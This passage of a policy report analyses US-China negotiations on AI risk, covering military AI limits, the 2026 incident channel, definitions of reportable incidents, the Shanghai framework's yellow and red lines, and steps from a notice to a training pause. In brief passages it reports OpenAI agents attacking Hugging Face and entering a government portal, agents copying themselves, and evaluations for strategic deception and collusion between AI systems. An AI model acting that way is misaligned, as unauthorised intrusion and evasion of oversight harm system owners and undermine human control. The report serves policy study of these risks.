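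The plan is consistent with Bessent's account of Shenzhen, since a person could still order every major operation. But it is good evidence of what the United States is willing to fund. Each human check takes time, and a military that expects its opponent to skip the check has a reason to skip it too. Liao told VOA that the Chinese military also wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries.

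Anthropic wanted contractual limits that would keep its model out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA and Horowitz's co-author. Trump then demanded in a June memorandum that no company be able to disable or substantially change a system in military use without the government's approval.

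In this dispute, the evidence suggests that the administration objects to companies setting limits on autonomous weapons, rather than to any limit at all. If so, it could still accept a limit in a treaty, because it would have set that limit itself.

### Why a military limit makes a poor trigger

The table applies the four tests to the two leaders' understandings and to the rules on autonomous weapons.

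| | Named by both? | Same path to harm? | Observable sign? | Duty to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes, in both accounts of Lima | Yes for the final decision, unclear for warning systems | None | A restraint on use, with no duty to pause |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Only on Bessent's account | Unclear | None agreed | A restraint on use, with no duty to pause |
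| Unacceptable autonomous weapons | China names them; the US reviews weapons one by one | No | Perhaps a weapon's design, if inspectors could see it | US officials must review; China has published no comparable rule |

The nuclear understanding does best on the first two tests, where its main weakness is that the American president who agreed to it has left office and his successor has cancelled the related framework. All three fail as triggers because they restrict what a military may do with a system without specifying any capability that training would produce.

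Unlike the weapons and hacking risks, the risk of handing a launch decision to a machine does not begin at a point in a model's training that testers can at least try to find. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system meant to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. It did not need modern AI. A government could breach the Lima understanding today with decades-old software, and a pause in training frontier models would not prevent or undo that.

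An army might use an extremely capable model to sort supplies and translate documents without breaking either understanding, so neither is a reason to stop training such a model.

Negotiators could try to specify the missing capability, perhaps by agreeing to pause if any model, acting alone, could plan and direct a simulated military campaign better than experienced staff officers. The simulation would be fairly easy to score, but each side would have to reveal how it fights to make the test realistic. The agreement would also require the first side whose model passed to announce the result and stop, just when it had gained a large military advantage.

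Breaches of a limit on use are no easier to detect. Inspectors can examine a missile, but an autonomous weapon and a remotely operated one may differ only in software, which an operator can change after the inspectors leave. The clearest sign of a breach would be a war that no human had ordered, and a pause in training would then come too late to help.

Defenders of these understandings can reasonably reply that, at Lima, two rival nuclear powers named one decision that machines must not make and published the same sentence about it in both languages. The two countries have not done as much for weapons of mass destruction or runaway agents. The rule is short, applies equally to both, and does not depend on who leads in AI.

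The reply supports further talks more than it supports a trigger. The Lima agreement was easier to reach because neither leader wanted a computer to start a nuclear war and neither had to give up a weapon. Limits that require the two countries to give something up, such as a pause in AI training, are harder to agree on. Around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Reuters that he liked the idea of a joint limit on nuclear weapons but would find it very difficult to negotiate, as 張 also reports.

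The two militaries could still make the understandings more useful in their own field by defining "involved" for a short list of actions, such as launching ballistic missiles or attacking warning satellites, and by explaining to each other which human roles their procedures protect. Liao notes a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors might start, widen or prolong a war. Officers from both countries could write some without revealing their actual plans.

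If a pause covered training by or for the armed forces, each government would need a way to check the other's military computing sites. If the pause exempted military training, a company could continue a paused run under a defence contract.

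## What the two governments have said together, and proposals for a common threshold

Apart from the two understandings on nuclear launch and major military actions, the United States and China have agreed on very little wording about the dangers of AI. The most specific text both have accepted on civilian risks dates from 2023. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and open an incident channel, but named no risks. Researchers and former officials have since suggested additions, such as lists of reportable incidents and levels of danger at which training would slow or stop.

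### Joint texts before 2026

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation, and also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

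The declaration therefore covers hacking, biological risks and loss of control, and no later text accepted by both governments covers all three. But the signatories promised only to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which they expected to differ. They did not say how to recognise the dangers or what governments should do about them. Also, it was the Biden administration that signed for the United States.

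The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to setting a threshold. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, said they would work on identifying the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples were a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a more general declaration, which the United States refused to sign.

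In Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu AI went further than its government. It joined 15 other developers in promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no government enforces the pledge.

The two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024, both adopted by consensus, have wider support but cover catastrophic risks less. The American resolution, adopted in March, promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, is about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

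| Text | Weapons | Hacking | Loss of control | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology only | Yes | Yes | Joint study, separate policies |
| US-sponsored UN resolution, March 2024 | No | Only as security of AI systems | No | Appeals to states |
| China-sponsored UN resolution, July 2024 | No | No | No | Help with building capacity |
| Dialogue and channel, September 2026 | No | No | No | More talks and an incident channel |

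The March resolution contains the closest thing to a stop rule that both governments have accepted. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. This appeal would be a poor starting point for a pause in training because it is not binding, it concerns the use of finished systems, and the two governments disagree deeply about what human rights law requires.

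### The September agreement in two versions

The 2026 agreement grew out of trade talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss economic matters. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI part of the meeting in one sentence that names no topics. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it was part of their trade consultation mechanism, according to Qin's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

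Before the leaders met, Bessent named out-of-control agents as one of the main risks on which he wanted agreement, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). In May he had spoken of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the United States had also proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents related to national security.

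None of these details appeared in the summit statements. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant sentences from both.

| Element | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
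| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions otherwise match closely, so the officials probably worked from an agreed text. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept its usual term. This could affect what the channel covers. If the federal definition that Trump ordered in September limits "SI" to the most advanced systems, Beijing could count an accident with an older system as an incident when Washington would not.

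Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's qualifier about national security, the only public hint of a threshold, was gone.

Holding the AI talks within the trade mechanism has advantages and drawbacks. Bessent and He are senior and meet regularly, so the subject is unlikely to be neglected in a committee. But the main technical bodies, CAISI and TC260, belong to other parts of their governments. Either side could also trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chips. Roytburg reports that looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. The two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News'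 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks early.

The governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They have not explained which communication line they would use if a military AI system caused an incident, or if nobody yet knew whether an attacking agent was military or civilian.

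### From the September summit to the November exchange

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not promise to slow development, and he told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

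Exchanging testing practices would still help the two governments set a trigger. The measured signs proposed for weapons and hacking all need tests that both governments trust, and specialists can compare methods without agreeing on what should happen when the trigger is met. Sharing a method is also much easier than sharing the results for a particular model.

The most detailed account of the Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that the two sides had run short of time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. The article sets out three directions for the talks:

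- common standards for classifying and grading risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour is a serious loss of control
- the scope, deadlines and content of incident notices, and what happens if a government fails to send one
- a wider framework in which China takes full part and more countries have a say

The second item goes further than anything in the September statements because it would attach a consequence to failing to report. But a government could avoid that consequence by reporting on time and still let its companies continue training. The article's authority is also uncertain. State media accounts like this one often reflect official thinking, but Chinese officials can disown them more easily than a ministry statement.

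Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for Trump but notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when they would come or how they would apply. "Joint guardrails" could refer to the channel from September, the understanding on military decisions or something still to be negotiated.

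The leaders' meeting seems to have been separate from the AI dialogue that the two governments had scheduled. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, had a caption that still described the dialogue as due that month. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November and reported that officials had held several rounds of preparation, online and in person, on the agenda and participants. This is a single newspaper's report of a plan, and it does not show that the dialogue took place or what the officials discussed.

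Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the talks from accidents to prevention and fit the American interest in testing before release. It would still leave the training of unreleased models outside the agreement.

### What should set off a notice

Specialists have tried to supply the missing definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says the channel could help if an American AI agent accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, because Washington would need a way to assure Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack.

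Three analysts interviewed by VOA would draw the boundary differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely reason for a notice is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that seriously harm people, property or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and surprising behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

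The table applies their suggestions to three real events and one hypothetical case.

| Event | Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Yes, as an accident |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government health data portal | No, unless it also entered American or Chinese systems | Probably not | Yes, if it happened during research |
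| Hackers use Claude Code against about thirty organisations | Unclear, because people directed it | Depends on the damage | Yes, as an attack |
| A laboratory finds that an unreleased model helps novices make a pathogen | No | No, because nobody has suffered harm | Unclear, because an ability is not an accident |

Chan's rule would produce the fewest notices, and a government would find each one hard to ignore. But it would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which did the most to create interest in the channel. Triolo's rule would catch such an attack early, but agents probe websites constantly, so the governments would need to exclude trivial cases. Sisson's categories are the broadest, but they include deliberate attacks, and a government would not report an attack it had ordered.

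The last row of the table, the discovery of a dangerous ability in a laboratory, matters most for a pause because that is the best moment to stop training. None of the three suggestions would clearly require notice of such a discovery.

Triolo points out that both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and technical staff at existing or new safety institutions could run the channel. He also thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. If a report explained how an agent broke into a system, the recipient could use the same method.

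### The case for convergence

Some observers think the governments are closer to a common threshold than their joint statements suggest. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. It identifies four risks on which governments are converging: cyber escalation, biological and chemical uplift, large-scale persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control.

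Alongside this list, the article proposes that governments set a common threshold for models that need extra scrutiny, test those models before release, adopt the same definition of a critical incident, and require companies to report one within about 72 hours. The proposed definition includes theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and a significant loss of control.

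The proposed threshold is a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations, combined with abilities well beyond earlier models. A cluster that just met the hardware threshold in Biden's order, running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, would reach the lower end of the band after about 29 days and the upper end after about 290. If the two governments chose opposite ends, the same training run could cross one government's compute threshold more than eight months before the other's.

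The evidence for this band is also weaker for China than for the other countries cited. The article puts a special tier in TC260's framework near 10²⁶ operations. That is hard to reconcile with the first two editions, since TC260 gave no number in the first and graded risks in the second by intelligence, application and scale. For the United States, the article cites the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two members of Congress that does not commit the government. The administration's current order on frontier models relies on a classified cyber test.

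Agreement on the four risks is also uneven. Siddiqui and colleagues found little recognition in Chinese documents that persuasion is a danger, and the Trump administration has ordered references to misinformation removed from NIST's framework. Persuasion is therefore the least promising of the four risks for agreement between the two governments. The article calls loss of control the most debated of the four.

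The 72-hour reporting deadline would be useful, but its value depends on when the 72 hours start. If they had started when the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, the deadline would have been 14 July, six days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If they had started at OpenAI's discovery, the deadline would have been 23 July. Starting at discovery is fairer to the developer, but it rewards poor monitoring because a company doesn't have to report what it hasn't noticed. Negotiators could reduce this problem by also starting the 72 hours when the developer should reasonably have known.

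The article argues persuasively that several governments are building similar tools at about the same time, but much of its evidence comes from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, American states and a Chinese laboratory, so it is less persuasive about the United States and China in particular.

### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for developers. It is not a government document and does not bind the Chinese state or other Chinese companies. Unlike the official Chinese frameworks, however, it explicitly links a dangerous test result to a halt in development.

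The framework has two kinds of threshold, which divide models into three zones. A *yellow line* is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, and a *red line* marks a risk that the developer should not tolerate.

| Zone | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable risk | Routine deployment and continued monitoring |
| Yellow | Early warning line crossed | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
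| Red | Intolerable risk | Suspend development, deployment or both |

Evaluators judge a danger by considering three things together: the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the ability that would make the harm possible. A model with strong hacking skills is more dangerous when it has internet access and criminals can use it than when a few researchers run it in a sealed test environment. Considering all three is more realistic than relying on a single score, but it leaves more room for disagreement, because two evaluators could accept the same score and still differ about the environment.

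The laboratory published test results the same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It covered seven areas, and no model crossed a red line in any of them:

- *Hacking and uncontrolled AI research*: no model crossed the yellow line.
- *Self-copying and strategic deception*: most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.
- *Persuasion and manipulation*: most models were in the yellow zone.
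- *Biological and chemical risks*: the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.
- *Collusion between AI systems*: the researchers treated this as a separate area of risk.

These results are more than a year old, and models have since become much better, especially at hacking. The results are therefore better evidence that the method works than of what current models can do. The Chinese state-backed laboratory and OpenAI used different tests for biological risk, but neither could confidently rule it out. OpenAI decided to apply stronger safeguards for that reason in the same month as the laboratory's result.

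A government could adopt this scheme instead of inventing one, but it would have to make the red zone's advice mandatory and have someone other than the developer make the judgement. The US government would also want a reason to accept thresholds set in Shanghai, so a joint group would probably have to redo the tests even if it kept the zones.

### One line or several levels

Liu Chong, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, prefers levels of response over a fixed red line. He also wants the two countries to develop shared terms for when training should slow or stop. His proposal addresses a pause more directly than most of the others, which concern notices, tests or release. He does not speak for the government, but his institute advises it.

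With a single fixed threshold, each government knows in advance what it has agreed to, and neither can bargain over the consequence after the danger has arrived. The threshold can also be worded briefly enough to translate precisely. The disadvantage is that the consequence depends on one measurement, and measurements contain errors.

Suppose the two governments agreed to stop training whenever a model succeeded in at least 50 percent of attempts at a standard hacking task. A model whose true success rate is 45 percent is below the threshold, but if evaluators test it 100 times, it has about an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least 50 times by luck. Both countries would then stop training because of a false alarm. A model with a true rate of 55 percent would have about a 13 percent chance of succeeding fewer than 50 times, and training would continue when it should have stopped.

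With levels, the first result would lead only to a second test. If evaluators from both countries then ran 1,000 attempts, the chance that the 45 percent model would reach the line again would be less than one in 1,000. The developer might have to limit access to the model while it waited, but that is a much smaller burden than a national halt. Both governments would find it easier to admit that a model had reached the first level, because the admission would not immediately stop their companies.

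For weapons risks, levels would also allow a response between stopping on suspicion and waiting for proof. A developer that cannot rule out a danger could be required to strengthen its safeguards and temporarily limit larger training runs, with a full pause only if a laboratory trial confirmed the danger.

Using levels gives the governments another chance to delay at every step. A government under pressure from its companies could question the first result, ask for a different test network and then argue about whether the safeguards were strong enough. An agreement might produce years of warnings at the lower levels without ever requiring a pause. Lower levels also do little about a fast-moving event, such as an agent copying itself to new machines while officials discuss which level applies.

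The two approaches overlap because each level needs a boundary, which is itself a fixed line. The Shanghai framework has two such lines. The choice is how many lines to draw and what each should trigger. For a measured ability, levels are probably better because the first result is often uncertain and there is usually time to check it. For an attack by a runaway agent, a fixed rule with a short automatic pause is better because waiting is dangerous and an intrusion either happened or did not.

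Levels are useful only if reaching the top one has an automatic consequence. If the governments agreed only to "consult" at every level, they would have a more elaborate version of their existing channel.

### From a notice to a duty to pause

The September agreement supplies a line of communication. The following steps would turn a message on that line into a duty to stop training.

1. *Reporting at home.* Each government would require its developers to report defined incidents and dangerous test results. California's SB 53 already covers stolen weights and loss of control, and New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of about 72 hours, but these are state laws. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could go first and build trust. It could test the reporting rules, but an American state cannot conclude a treaty with China.
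2. *A common definition.* The governments would write the same list of incidents and abilities in English and Chinese, with numbers where possible. "Serious" and "loss of control" would not be enough.
3. *A duty to notify.* A named office would have to tell its counterpart within a fixed time and include enough detail for the other side to judge the event.
4. *Confirmation.* Experts from both countries, or a third party both trusted, would check the claim, since each government would have an interest in the answer.
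5. *An automatic response.* The agreement would state which training runs must stop, in which country and for how long. A rule that stopped only the developer responsible would be easier to accept. A shared trigger stops developers in both countries, so neither gains from the other's accident.
6. *Legal power.* Each government would need the authority to order a halt. Washington would probably need a new law or another existing power, because Trump's June order does not provide one. Beijing has more influence over its companies, but it has not published a rule on when training must stop.
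7. *Proof of compliance.* Inspectors or monitoring equipment would have to show that large computing clusters were no longer training the models covered.
8. *A way out.* The governments would decide in advance what evidence ends the pause and what happens if the experts disagree.

The Hugging Face attack shows how these steps would work in practice. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so a 72-hour rule would have required a notice to Beijing by 23 July. A provisional pause could have started then in both countries. METR published its independent findings on 26 August. If the agreement had required such findings before training resumed, the pause would have lasted almost five weeks, whereas OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training for two weeks.

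The first three steps would be worth taking even if the governments never agreed on the others, because they reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. The fifth step would be the first to require a sacrifice. Chinese companies that had done nothing wrong would have had to stop for five weeks because of a mistake at OpenAI, and American companies could have to do the same after an accident in China.

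Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a different order to the UN Security Council on 23 September. As Roytburg describes it, countries would begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts. This is quicker because a telephone line doesn't require inspections, but it postpones the verification that a pause depends on.

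### Resistance to slowing down

The American government has explicitly opposed global regulation of AI. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Two days later, hours before he met Xi at the White House, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but also said that it had some bad elements and needed watching.

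Trump's remark about joint guardrails came a day or two later. The two positions are compatible if he objects mainly to rules made by international bodies and accepts a deal between two leaders. That would improve the prospects for a bilateral trigger. But ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that he has also said "whoever wins with AI wins", and a pause conflicts with that view whoever negotiates it.

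China's resistance is less direct. Trump claimed that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", but Xi did not say so. Xi said at the White House that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development under human control. He has repeatedly asked for control and cooperation without asking anyone to slow AI development.

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and opposes efforts to obstruct other countries' development of AI. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 member countries, and promotes it to developing countries as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A pause that froze an American lead would fit that description. Beijing would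 therefore have trouble defending such a pause to its partners unless it came with access to chips or models.

American specialists mostly expect modest results. Chan thinks a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, though he adds that Trump is freer to allow talks because he is confident in the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September agreement might already be close to the most the two countries could agree to. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard for either side to accept limits.

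These forecasts describe what current leaders want, which a serious accident could quickly change. Pressure in the other direction continued in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Such controls slow only China's training, and they give Beijing a reason to suspect that an American proposal for a joint pause is meant to do the same.
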